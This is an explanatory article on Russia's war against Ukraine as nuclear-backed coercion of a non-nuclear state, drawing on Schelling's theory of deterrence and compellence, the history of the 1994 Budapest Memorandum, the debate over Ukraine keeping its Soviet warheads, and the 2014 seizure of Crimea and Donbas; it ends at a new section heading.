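# Russia's war on Ukraine as nuclear-backed coercion of a non-nuclear state

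## Coercion among three parties: the attacker, the target and its patrons

Russia's war on Ukraine began in 2014, when Russian forces occupied Crimea and part of the Donbas region in the east, and grew into a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, while Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Ukraine had Soviet warheads on its soil at independence in 1991 but gave them up after Russia, the United States and Britain pledged in 1994 to respect its borders. Since 2022 the United States and many European states have armed and funded Ukraine but have not sent troops to fight, partly because they fear a nuclear war with Russia.

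The war was continuing in early December 2026. Russian, Ukrainian and US negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and agreed on a large prisoner exchange, but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reported daily Russian attacks on Kyiv in the week before 4 December.

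Coercion means using threats or force to change what another state does. It differs from plain conquest because the target still has a choice, which the attacker tries to influence. In this war, Russia is the attacker and Ukraine is the target. The patrons are the outside states that arm, fund or protect Ukraine, chiefly the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

### Who may have the bomb, and who has a promise of defence

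The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets the rules on holding nuclear weapons (UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament, publishes the full text). Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify, and no other country can join them by building weapons later. Under Article I, the five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, every other member undertakes not to make or receive them. A member may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

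Some countries have nuclear weapons outside these rules. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states: the five plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They estimate that the nine together had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

For a country like Ukraine, the most important feature of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that no article obliges anyone to defend a state that has renounced nuclear weapons. A state that wants such a promise has to get it elsewhere, usually from an alliance. The treaty does commit all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and its preamble recalls the duty under the UN Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force against other states.

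Estonia belongs to NATO, and under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty the members regard an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, though each decides for itself what action to take. Ukraine is only a partner. NATO countries may send it weapons, train its soldiers and share intelligence with it, but they may also stop. As Chyba (2025) points out in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia knew before it invaded that no treaty obliged NATO to defend Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the signatories pledged to respect Ukraine's borders but did not promise to fight for them.

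Chyba compares Ukraine with Narva, an Estonian border city where 88 percent of the people are ethnic Russians. In June 2022 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that Narva and other places Peter the Great had captured were Russian "from time immemorial". Russia has not attacked Narva, and Chyba concludes that Article 5 appears to matter. The evidence is thin, because Russia is occupied with fighting in Ukraine, as Chyba also says, and might have left Estonia alone for that reason.

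### Deterrence, compellence and extended deterrence

The standard vocabulary of coercion comes largely from the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*. Deterrence means using a threat to keep someone from doing something. The threatening side makes its threat and waits, and if the threat works, it never has to carry it out. On the day of the full-scale invasion, Putin warned anyone "who tries to stand in our way" of consequences they had never seen in their history. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison 2025) treats the line as typical of Russia's nuclear intimidation. It was a deterrent threat because the outsiders it warned had not yet entered the war.

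Deterrence can work by punishment, as in that warning, or by denial, which means persuading an attacker that the attack will not succeed. Western arms for Ukraine, such as air-defence batteries and artillery shells, contribute to denial. They make further conquest harder, whatever Russia thinks of NATO's willingness to retaliate.

Schelling coined the term "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone do something, or stop doing it. Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities during negotiations over territory works this way, with the pain continuing until Ukraine gives ground or Russia gives up. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence. The coercing state has to move first and keep up the pressure despite the harm to itself. It needs some kind of deadline, or the victim can put off yielding indefinitely. It also has to make clear how much it wants, since a demand to "go back"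 doesn't specify how far.

A coercer also has to convince its victim that yielding will end the matter. If someone says "move back a mile and I won't shoot", the victim must believe that he won't then demand a second mile. Schelling thought little besides a long record of keeping one's word could show this in advance. Russia pledged in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and has invaded twice since, which makes any Russian offer of peace in return for land harder to believe.

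Some threats fall between deterrence and compellence. Schelling observed that a threat meant to make an opponent stop something it is already doing resembles compellence in part, because the opponent must change course. A Russian warning against sending a type of missile that no patron has yet sent is ordinary deterrence. A demand that the patrons end deliveries they have been making for years is closer to compellence and should be harder to enforce.

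Extended deterrence is a promise to defend another state, with nuclear weapons if necessary, in order to deter attacks on it. Such a promise is hard to make believable. Schelling wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The war in Ukraine is a fairly direct test of extended deterrence, because weapons for Ukraine travel through NATO countries and Russia has chosen not to strike the supply lines there, despite strong military reasons to do so. Chyba leaves open whether this is due to fear of nuclear weapons or fear of war with a much stronger alliance. The two are hard to distinguish because such a war could turn nuclear.

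### The threat that leaves something to chance

It is puzzling that Russia's nuclear threats against NATO should frighten anyone, because a deliberate Russian nuclear attack on the United States, Britain or France would be close to suicide. Each has a second-strike capability, meaning that it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack.

Schelling answered a general form of this question in *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter he first published in 1960. He argued that a threat that one "may" act is, as a rule, weak, because the threatener will decide later and everyone can guess that he will prefer to stay alive. The threat is more believable when the final decision is not entirely his. In a crisis, forces go on alert and leaders have little time. Someone may misread a radar signal or an enemy's intentions, or a commander may exceed his orders,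 and war can then start without either government choosing it. A state that deepens the crisis raises this risk for both sides, and its threat to do so is believable because carrying it out doesn't require a suicidal decision.

He illustrates this with a quarrel in a rowing boat. If one passenger threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other may well start rowing.

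A threat that carries a small risk of nuclear war can be credible even when a threat of certain war is not. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that both sides count a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, and that the country they are quarrelling over is worth 30 to the attacker and 10 to the patron. Nobody would believe a threat of certain war, because the attacker would lose 1,000 to gain 30. A 2 percent risk of war gives each side an expected loss of 20. The attacker can accept that to gain 30, but the patron, with only 10 at stake, does better to stand aside. The side that cares more about the outcome can tolerate more risk, so each has a reason to appear to care more. Chyba suggests that Russia may have invoked its nuclear weapons partly to convey that Putin regards the fate of Ukraine as almost a matter of survival.

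Schelling imagined a state exposing its adversary and itself to a 1 percent risk of disaster for every week the adversary holds out. Over a year, the total risk would be about 41 percent. A coercing state that really ran such a risk would need a quick answer, for its own sake as much as its victim's.

Schelling called the tactic brinkmanship and defined it as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that the state creating it does not fully control. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where a person may slip despite every effort not to and drag down anyone roped to him. He used a slope rather than a cliff edge because a person can stand firmly at an edge and decide whether to jump.

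Schelling insisted that a state cannot raise the risk just by announcing that it has risen; it has to do something that actually raises it. The record of this war is mixed. Chyba reads the transfer of Russian tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range ones, for use on or near a battlefield) to Belarus as a move in Schelling's spirit, since it added little to Russia's military power but created another way for an accident or error to happen. Allison stresses Russia's caution. The steps that would loosen control include taking warheads out of storage and pairing them with missiles for a strike, or giving local commanders authority to fire. There is no clear evidence that Russia has delegated such authority, and the Belarusian president has no control over the weapons in his country. On that evidence, Russia has talked about losing control far more than it has actually risked doing so.

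Later scholars have looked for the element of chance in leaders' own reactions. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argued in 2023 that Schelling paid too little attention to the people who make the decisions. No leader can be sure how another will react to fear, anger or humiliation, and that uncertainty can make a nuclear threat credible even if every warhead is securely controlled. This argument fits Russia fairly well because so much there depends on one man.

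No one has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but that does not show whether the risk was small or large. Schelling would point out that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. The patrons had to decide what to send Ukraine without knowing how large the risk was.

### Why the nuclear threats go mostly to the patrons

Most of Schelling's examples have two parties, while this war has three. He knew of similar cases, such as the Hungarian uprising of 1956, which Soviet troops put down while Western governments stayed out. He thought they stayed out because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk, even though they did not consider the Soviet Union the stronger side.

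Russia fights Ukraine with conventional forces, but it addresses most of its nuclear threats to Ukraine's patrons, which it does not fight openly. According to Chyba, Russia wants to keep NATO from intervening directly and to limit the quantity and quality of Western weapons and the ways Ukraine may use them. If the threats succeed, Ukraine may run short of ammunition at the front or be barred from firing a missile at an airfield across the border. The political scientist Mark Bell, whom Chyba quotes, describes nuclear weapons as "a shield behind which Russia can engage in aggression".

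Aiming nuclear threats mainly at Ukraine's patrons makes sense on Schelling's logic. Ukrainians are already in a war for their country's existence, so a further danger is less likely to change their minds. The patrons are at peace, have less at stake in Ukraine, and have a great deal to lose in a nuclear war. They can also lower their own risk by sending less aid. In September 2022, however, as Russia moved to annex four Ukrainian regions, Putin warned that it would use every weapon available to protect its territorial integrity. That warning also concerned Ukrainians directly, because their soldiers were fighting in those regions.

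Ukraine's patrons also threaten Russia. President Joe Biden wrote in May 2022 that the United States would neither send troops to fight in Ukraine nor attack Russian forces, so long as Russia did not attack America or its allies. This was consistent with the Cold War practice of avoiding direct clashes between the two sides' forces, but it also implied that an attack on an ally could bring the United States into the war. After Putin's September speech, American officials warned of "catastrophic" consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Ukraine also sends signals, and Western governments do not always agree with one another, so when a message is meant for one government, others may interpret it differently.

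A promise helps persuade a country to live without nuclear weapons, and an invasion later breaks that promise. The invader then signals that outsiders who interfere risk nuclear war, and each patron decides what to send, how soon and with what restrictions. Those decisions change what the target can do on the battlefield, and therefore what the invader can hope to extract. This coercion may fail at any step. For instance, the patrons may discount the signal, or the target may fight on with less than it asked for.

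### Outline of events, 1991 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Ukraine becomes independent, with Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil | Chyba |
| 5 December 1994 | Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States sign the Budapest Memorandum | Chyba |
| 2014 | Russia occupies Crimea and part of the Donbas | Chyba |
| 24 February 2022 | Russia begins its full-scale invasion | Chyba |
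| May 2022 | Biden states the limits of American involvement | Allison |
| September 2022 | Russia moves to annex four Ukrainian regions; Putin issues a new nuclear warning | Allison |
| Autumn 2022 | Russian forces retreat from the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson | Allison |
| 2023 | Russia deploys tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus | Allison |
| June 2024 | Russian and Belarusian forces hold their first joint exercise with such weapons | Allison |
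| September 2024 | Putin announces changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine | Allison |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump begins a second term as US president | Allison |
| July 2025 | Britain and France declare that they can coordinate their nuclear forces | Chyba |
| 10–11 November 2026 | Russia, Ukraine and the United States hold talks in Abu Dhabi | Xinhua |
| 4 December 2026 | European, Ukrainian and American officials meet online to prepare for further talks | Fenbert |
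| 7 December 2026 | The Kremlin says that it has no plans for another three-way round before the end of the year | Xinhua |

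## What the 1994 Budapest Memorandum promised

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 4,400 of its nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Only Russia and the United States had more. By June 1996 Ukraine had sent them all to Russia. In return it received reactor fuel, money, debt relief and the commitments in the six-paragraph Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. Ukraine probably could not have fired the weapons on its own, and the memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine.

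### The arsenal and who controlled it

The fullest account of the nuclear weapons in Ukraine is *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), by an American diplomat who helped negotiate their removal. It lists 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukrainian silos: 46 SS-24s with ten warheads each and 130 older SS-19s with six each, or 1,240 warheads in all. The Soviet Union had built them to hit the United States. Two air bases held 44 heavy bombers and their nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Altogether Ukraine had some 1,900 strategic warheads, meaning those for long-range missiles and bombers, which was more than Britain, France and China had combined. It also had about 2,500 tactical warheads, though some estimates go as high as 4,000. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, gives a lower strategic total of 1,656, differing from Pifer only on the bombers.

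In July 1990, before Ukraine was independent, its parliament, the Rada, declared that the country would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The Chornobyl reactor disaster four years earlier had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. The motive was also political, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime*. Few Ukrainians knew how large the arsenal was, but leaders who did thought Moscow's central control of it would slow their drive for independence.

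Ukraine soon had second thoughts, which *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) dates from an ultimatum during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. The hardliners behind the coup sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv, where he told Ukraine's leaders to obey the new regime or the army would move in.

Ukrainian troops gained physical custody of the weapons during 1992 and 1993, as the units that manned the missiles and guarded the warhead bunkers swore loyalty to Ukraine. American officials assumed that Russian guards stood at the bunkers, and learned only in autumn 1993 that there were none. Pifer found that Russian commanders were not much worried, because they had served alongside the Ukrainian officers and trusted them. But the Russians had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

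On 25 December 1991 the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the nuclear launch codes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Five days later the former Soviet republics decided that Yeltsin would make any decision to use nuclear weapons in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Accounts differ on how much control this gave Ukraine in practice. According to Pifer, launching missiles from Ukraine required orders from both the Russian rocket forces' headquarters and the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, who once held out an envelope that he said contained his codes. Mearsheimer, writing at the time, thought Ukraine had the right to veto a launch but could not enforce it. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes an official American history according to which the codes stayed in the rocket army's underground command posts while the authority to launch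 "remained in Moscow".

On all three accounts, Kyiv could at most block a missile launch. That veto might have kept Ukraine out of another country's nuclear war, but it could not deter Russia, because the missiles could not be launched without Russia's order. The bombers are a partial exception, because Mearsheimer saw evidence that Ukraine might have had the final say over their use.

Budjeryn and Bunn (2020), in *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, think Ukraine had the scientists and industry to develop what it lacked for full control of the arsenal in a fairly short time. They also mention reports that it was trying to get into the control systems. Keeping the arsenal in working order would have been much harder. Shortly after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which ran the missiles, spent a day discussing this with officials from the foreign and defence ministries. The warheads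 needed delicate handling and lasted 10 to 15 years at most. They contained tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion but decays and needs replacing. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be sure that ageing warheads would work. Many of the warheads and missiles would expire by the end of the 1990s. The officers could not estimate the exact cost of a Ukrainian nuclear industry, but it would certainly have been billions of dollars and perhaps tens of billions.

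The government never mentioned this review in public. Pifer suspects that it did not want to weaken its bargaining position, which is plausible because weapons that were about to expire would have been worth less in negotiations.

Other evidence suggests that Ukraine might have overcome the technical obstacles. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, cites a 1993 Ukrainian feasibility study which found that the country could start enriching uranium in five to seven years. Ukraine's rocket designers may also have had a Soviet warhead design. On this view, Ukraine lacked the political will to build a bomb rather than the skill. Both accounts can be true if Ukraine could have built one only after several years, at great expense, and over Russian and American objections.

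### The bargaining, 1992 to 1994

Ukraine's government was willing to give up the nuclear weapons but wanted several things settled first. It wanted something to replace the security the weapons were supposed to provide, and payment for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which can be diluted into fuel for power stations. Because Ukraine's economy was collapsing, it needed others to pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. It also wanted a say in how and where the dismantling took place.

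Some officials in President George H. W. Bush's administration liked the idea of a nuclear Ukraine as a hedge against a resurgent Russia. But James Baker, the secretary of state, wanted no nuclear rivalries between Moscow and its neighbours, and nobody in the government challenged him. Washington also wanted to bring START I into force, the treaty Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July 1991 to cut both sides' strategic forces. Russia would not let it take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as non-nuclear states.

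The three countries promised to do so in the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, which also made them parties to START I. Kravchuk promised in an accompanying letter to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine within seven years. A senior Ukrainian official later told Pifer that after Lisbon only the terms were in question. The last tactical weapons had already left Ukraine by early May. Kravchuk had stopped the shipments in March, complaining that he had no proof Russia was dismantling the warheads, but they resumed within weeks. Ukraine had not yet been paid for the uranium in the warheads, and this grievance remained unresolved for two years.

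Kyiv most wanted a binding American commitment to its security. *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn 2018) introduces Ukrainian archival documents that record how hard Ukrainian diplomats worked, unsuccessfully, to get one in 1992 and 1993. In July 1993 Borys Tarasyuk, the deputy foreign minister, proposed a treaty on security guarantees, which American officials flatly rejected.

Baker had at first been reluctant to offer even a political statement, because he expected every other post-Soviet state to ask for the same. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, saw that Washington could restate its existing promises in a new document naming Ukraine. Once Ukraine joined the NPT, it would automatically come under America's standing pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. The United States had also promised every signatory of the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord on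 European security, that it would respect their borders and refrain from force and economic coercion. Baker accepted on the condition that the document created no new obligations. Most of the later memorandum follows from Timbie's idea.

Russia and Ukraine nearly settled the rest by themselves. In September 1993 Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced at Massandra, in Crimea, that all the warheads would go to Russia within two years of ratification and that Ukraine would get reactor fuel in exchange. The deal collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv accused Kravchuk of giving away too much, and Russia complained that one of his advisers had struck the word "all" from the text. In November the Rada ratified START I with conditions, one of which implied that Ukraine had to give up only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads.

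After Massandra the Americans took over as brokers. On 14 January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send every warhead to Russia, and Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium with fuel rods. As a first step, within ten months Russia was to supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the work and promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling.

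Two terms were too awkward to publish, so the presidents put them in private letters. Kravchuk committed Ukraine to giving up the last of its warheads by 1 June 1996, far sooner than the Rada expected. Yeltsin agreed to pay Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical warheads, but did not want other former Soviet republics to hear about it. The two governments later agreed that Russia would pay by writing off $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. Russia may not have given up much, since Ukraine could barely pay its gas bills.

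The United States offered Ukraine money but also applied pressure. Two days before the signing, Clinton stopped in Kyiv, found Kravchuk having second thoughts, and warned him that backing out could do major damage to relations with the United States. Pifer acknowledges that the threat of a rift with the West was implicit in the American approach. In Schelling's terms this was compellence, and it worked partly because Washington made clear what would follow if Ukraine complied. By March 1994, Washington was planning $700 million in aid.

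On 16 November 1994 the Rada voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT, but its resolution described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Belenkina and Zsámboki recount in *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* that the resolution also made membership conditional on security guarantees in a proper international legal document. Russia objected to the ownership claim. The Americans suggested that Ukraine hand over the resolution with a diplomatic note saying it was joining as a non-nuclear state, and negotiators agreed on the wording a few hours before the ceremony. The last warheads left Ukraine by train on 31 May 1996.

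### The six paragraphs

The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994) took effect on signature. The table paraphrases its commitments. The first five bind Russia, Britain and the United States, and the sixth also binds Ukraine.

| Paragraph | Commitment | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Always |
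| 2 | Refrain from threatening or using force against Ukraine's territory or independence, and never use weapons against it | Always, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows |
| 3 | Refrain from economic coercion meant to make Ukraine serve their interests | Always |
| 4 | Seek immediate UN Security Council action to assist Ukraine | If Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used" |
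| 5 | Not use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the NPT | Always, unless that state joins a nuclear-armed one in attacking them, their forces or their allies |
| 6 | Consult one another | If a situation raises a question about the commitments |

The first three paragraphs are promises of restraint. Britain and the United States gave up almost nothing by making them, since neither intended to attack or coerce Ukraine. Russia, however, was in dispute with Ukraine. In July 1993 the Russian parliament had voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the main port in Crimea, was a Russian city, and Moscow had at times cut gas deliveries to Ukraine. The promises therefore mainly restricted Russia, and Britain and the United States did not undertake to enforce them.

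Paragraph 4 is the only one that requires anyone to help Ukraine, and even after a nuclear attack it would only oblige the signatories to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The phrase "in which nuclear weapons are used" may apply only to the threat of aggression or to aggression as well. The second reading fits the paragraph's origins better, because it repeats a standard pledge to non-nuclear members of the NPT. Under that reading, an invasion with tanks and artillery does not trigger the obligation.

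Paragraph 5 rules out using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, except in response to an attack by Ukraine in association with a nuclear power. This exception is a possible loophole, because Russia could claim that Ukraine, armed with NATO's weapons, was making such an attack. A nuclear threat against Ukraine would fall under the general ban on threats in paragraph 2. Neither paragraph covers nuclear threats against the states supporting Ukraine, which are the kind Russia has mostly made.

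The consultation clause, a late addition, mattered a great deal to Kyiv because it was the closest thing in the memorandum to a procedure for disputes. The clause sets no deadline and does not say what happens if a signatory refuses to attend. In 2014 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea and did not attend the consultations that the other three signatories called.

The memorandum did not specify consequences for a violation, as Budjeryn and Bunn note. It contains no provision for arbitration and does not oblige any signatory to act against another. A Russian breach would not automatically trigger military action or asset freezes, and Britain and the United States would be free to choose their response.

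### "Assurance" and "guarantee"

American officials deliberately chose the word "assurance" over "guarantee", which to them meant a legally binding commitment like the one the United States had made to its NATO allies. Such a commitment would have needed the Senate's approval, and neither Bush nor Clinton wanted to ask for it. State Department lawyers reviewed the drafts to keep the commitments political rather than legal. They had the January document called a "statement" because "agreement" might have sounded binding.

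Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", *harantiya* in Ukrainian and *garantiya* in Russian. When diplomats met in Moscow in January 1994 to check that the three language versions of the Trilateral Statement matched, the Americans stated for the negotiating record that wherever "guarantee" appeared in the Ukrainian or Russian text, it was to have the sense of the English "assurance". The Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed this, so at least Kyiv's negotiators knew that Ukraine was getting assurances rather than guarantees.

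Most other people did not have access to the negotiating record. The memorandum's Ukrainian and Russian versions, which are as valid as the English one, have "guarantees" in their titles. Belenkina and Zsámboki quote a Hungarian newspaper that used the phrase "security guarantees" at the time of the ceremony. Ukraine published the text in a collection of its international treaties and registered it with the United Nations in October 2014.

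The choice of "assurances" over "guarantees" probably matters less than the argument over it suggests. In the English text, "assurances" appears only in the title, and the paragraphs use "commitment" and, in one case, "obligation". Changing the word in the title to "guarantees" would not add a promise to fight for Ukraine, or even to arm it. The content of the memorandum fell short of what Kyiv had asked for.

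The signatures still had some value. At a conference in 2019, Pifer and Tarasyuk, who had negotiated on opposite sides, agreed that the spirit of the memorandum bound the United States to take a keen interest in Ukraine's security, and that the West should have done more. But each government decides for itself how much a commitment in spirit requires.

### Should Ukraine have kept the weapons?

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in the summer of 1993 that the United States should reverse its policy and support Ukraine in keeping its nuclear weapons. He expected Russia to try to reconquer Ukraine. Russia was about three times as strong in population, output and industry, so he thought Ukraine's army would eventually lose. He believed that no outside power would offer a meaningful guarantee, which left nuclear weapons as the only deterrent. A Ukraine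 on the verge of defeat might well fire them, and Russia could not dismiss that possibility. He also thought Ukraine would keep the arsenal whatever anyone said, so the United States might as well help it do so safely.

He answered the objection that Russia could destroy the force first with a case deliberately unfavorable to Ukraine, in which a surprise attack destroys every bomber and 90 percent of the 176 missiles. The 18 surviving missiles, 13 SS-19s and 5 SS-24s, carry 128 warheads. If only a tenth of those get through, 13 Russian cities are hit.

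The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that Kyiv could launch the surviving missiles. Mearsheimer knew in 1993 that this was doubtful. He noted that Ukraine was developing its own command system and argued that, until it was ready, Russia could never be sure that Ukraine would not retaliate with a few warheads. That seems too confident, because Russian technicians serviced the warheads and the normal launch procedure ran through a Russian headquarters. Moscow knew more about the limits of this arsenal than one state usually knows about another's, and it would have had an incentive to strike before Ukraine overcame them.

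Mearsheimer's political forecasts have a mixed record. He was right that Ukraine would get no guarantee and that Russia was a danger, which many in the West did not believe then. Pifer wrote in 2011 that few had seen a risk of a major military clash. But Ukraine agreed to disarm within months of Mearsheimer's prediction that it never would. His dismissal of conventional defence also had critics. The political scientist Barry Posen sketched an alternative, described in the MIT Security Studies Program's *Barry Posen's 1994 defense concept for Ukraine*. Ukrainian forces would fight a delaying action in the east and hold a line west of the Dnipro river. Posen admitted that this would eventually fail without fuel, weapons and ammunition from abroad, but it did not depend on a promise from other countries to fight.

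Steven Miller answered Mearsheimer in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*. In *Case Against Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* he reduced the argument for the bomb to two claims, that it would stabilise a dangerous region and that it would give Ukraine the ultimate insurance against Russia. He took both seriously and allowed that together they looked convincing at first glance. The facts on control are a serious problem for both. For a period, probably of years, Ukraine would have been openly committed to becoming a nuclear power without yet having a force it could rely on. During that time the weapons would have offered little insurance and given Russia a motive for preventive war. Mearsheimer had anticipated this objection, arguing that Ukraine's large conventional army and the fear of even ragged retaliation would hold Russia back. But he also conceded that Western hostility would weaken deterrence,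 and Ukraine could expect that hostility.

Mariana Budjeryn's archival work suggests that the argument in Kyiv was often about ownership, though both men assumed it was about deterrence. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) draws on Ukrainian and American records and finds that Ukraine's central claim was to be the rightful owner, as an heir to the Soviet Union, of part of the Soviet arsenal, even if it meant to give that part up. American leaders, trained to think of nuclear weapons as deterrents, assumed that Ukraine wanted a deterrent.

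In July 1993 the Rada adopted a foreign-policy doctrine stating that Ukraine had its own nuclear weapons and would not use them. This makes no sense as deterrence, but it does as a claim of ownership, which the Rada repeated when it voted to give the weapons up. The claim also fits the fact that Ukraine could not fire the missiles but could demand payment for what was in them. The documents Budjeryn presents show that this position had a weakness, because Kyiv depended on Russian manufacturers to keep the warheads safe and worried that Moscow would use that dependence as leverage.

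Her findings undermine the popular story that Ukraine traded a working deterrent for a piece of paper, a story that Budjeryn (2016), in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?*, calls "facile". The findings do not prove that nobody wanted a deterrent. Some members of the Rada plainly did, and in July 1993 Kravchuk said that Ukraine would keep its 46 SS-24s, though he may have been bargaining.

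The age of the warheads further weakens the case that Ukraine should have kept them. The warheads in Ukraine in 1991 had a service life of 10 to 15 years, so they would have been useless or nearly useless by the time Russia took Crimea in 2014. To deter that invasion, Ukraine would have needed new warheads, and therefore its own enrichment plants, tritium supply and warhead factories. It would have had to build these in the 1990s, during an economic collapse, with Russia hostile and American aid in doubt. Ash Carter, who oversaw the American dismantling programme at the Pentagon and later became defence secretary, said in 2019 that he was unhappy with how the Budapest agreement had turned out but that Ukraine had still made the right choice. Carter was defending his own work, but anyone who disagrees with him still has to explain how Ukraine would have got through the years before its bomb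 was ready.

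## The invasions of 2014 and 2022

In the winter of 2013–14 protesters occupied the Maidan, Kyiv's central square, after Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, backed away from an agreement with the European Union. He fled in late February 2014, and within days Russian soldiers without insignia began to take over Crimea. Ukraine had security assurances under the Budapest Memorandum, but no ally with a duty to defend it.

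### Crimea and Donbas

Armed men seized the Crimean parliament on 27 February 2014. On 4 March, Putin told reporters that the men surrounding Ukrainian bases were local self-defence units, that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop, and that Russia was not considering annexation (Kremlin, *Vladimir Putin answered journalists' questions on the situation in Ukraine*, 2014). A referendum on joining Russia was held on 16 March, and Russia annexed Crimea two days later. In April, Putin acknowledged that Russian troops had taken part.

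Ukraine did not fight for the peninsula, although by Putin's count it had 22,000 service members there. It turned instead to the memorandum's consultation clause. On 5 March John Kerry, the US secretary of state, hosted a meeting in Paris with the British foreign secretary, William Hague, and Ukraine's acting foreign minister, Andriy Deshchytsia. The United States had invited Russia, but Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, stayed away, although he was in Paris that day and met several Western ministers. Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry source responds to reports Ukraine talks rejected* reports a ministry source's complaint that Deshchytsia had flown in on Kerry's plane and that no Ukrainian had asked to see Lavrov. That might excuse the lack of a separate meeting between Lavrov and Deshchytsia, but it does not explain why Russia declined to meet the other signatories together.

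The three foreign ministers who attended called on Russia to consult with Ukraine, asked for international observers and warned of political and economic consequences. In the UK government's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine on Budapest Memorandum* (2014), they also commended the new government in Kyiv for avoiding actions "that might escalate the situation". They issued this statement within a week of the seizure, while Russia was tightening its hold on Crimea.

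The United States proposed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming Ukraine's borders and declaring the coming referendum invalid. It had 42 co-sponsors, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Russia refuses to reaffirm its commitments to sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity*. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. On 27 March the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, backed Ukraine's territorial integrity in a non-binding resolution by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Russia kept Crimea, but Budjeryn and Bunn conclude that the United States and Britain fulfilled the letter of the memorandum.

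In April the conflict spread to the Donbas, where separatists seized towns with Russian leadership, money and heavy weapons. In August, when Ukrainian troops were close to defeating them, Russia sent in regular army units and reversed the course of the fighting. By March 2015 more than 6,000 people had died and 1.7 million had fled their homes, according to Antony Blinken, then the US deputy secretary of state. Two ceasefire deals reached in Minsk, in September 2014 and February 2015, reduced the fighting without ending it. Under the second, Ukraine would regain control of the border only as the last step, which never happened. Blinken (2015) pointed out in *On Transatlantic Cooperation and the Crisis in Ukraine* that until Ukraine controlled the border, Putin could send in men and weapons and restart the war whenever he liked.

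Russia also put economic pressure on Ukraine, which the memorandum forbids if the aim is to make Ukraine serve Russian interests. It imposed a trade embargo and withdrew a discount on gas. Putin called the gas decision purely commercial, because Ukraine owed the state company Gazprom about $1.5 billion. Ukraine was behind on its payments, so it is hard to prove that withdrawing the discount was coercion.

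On 19 February 2022, five days before Russia's full-scale invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the signatories under the consultation clause, Euromaidan Press reported. He announced a fourth attempt and said that if it failed, Ukraine would have the right to doubt everything it had agreed to in 1994.

### Russia's legal arguments

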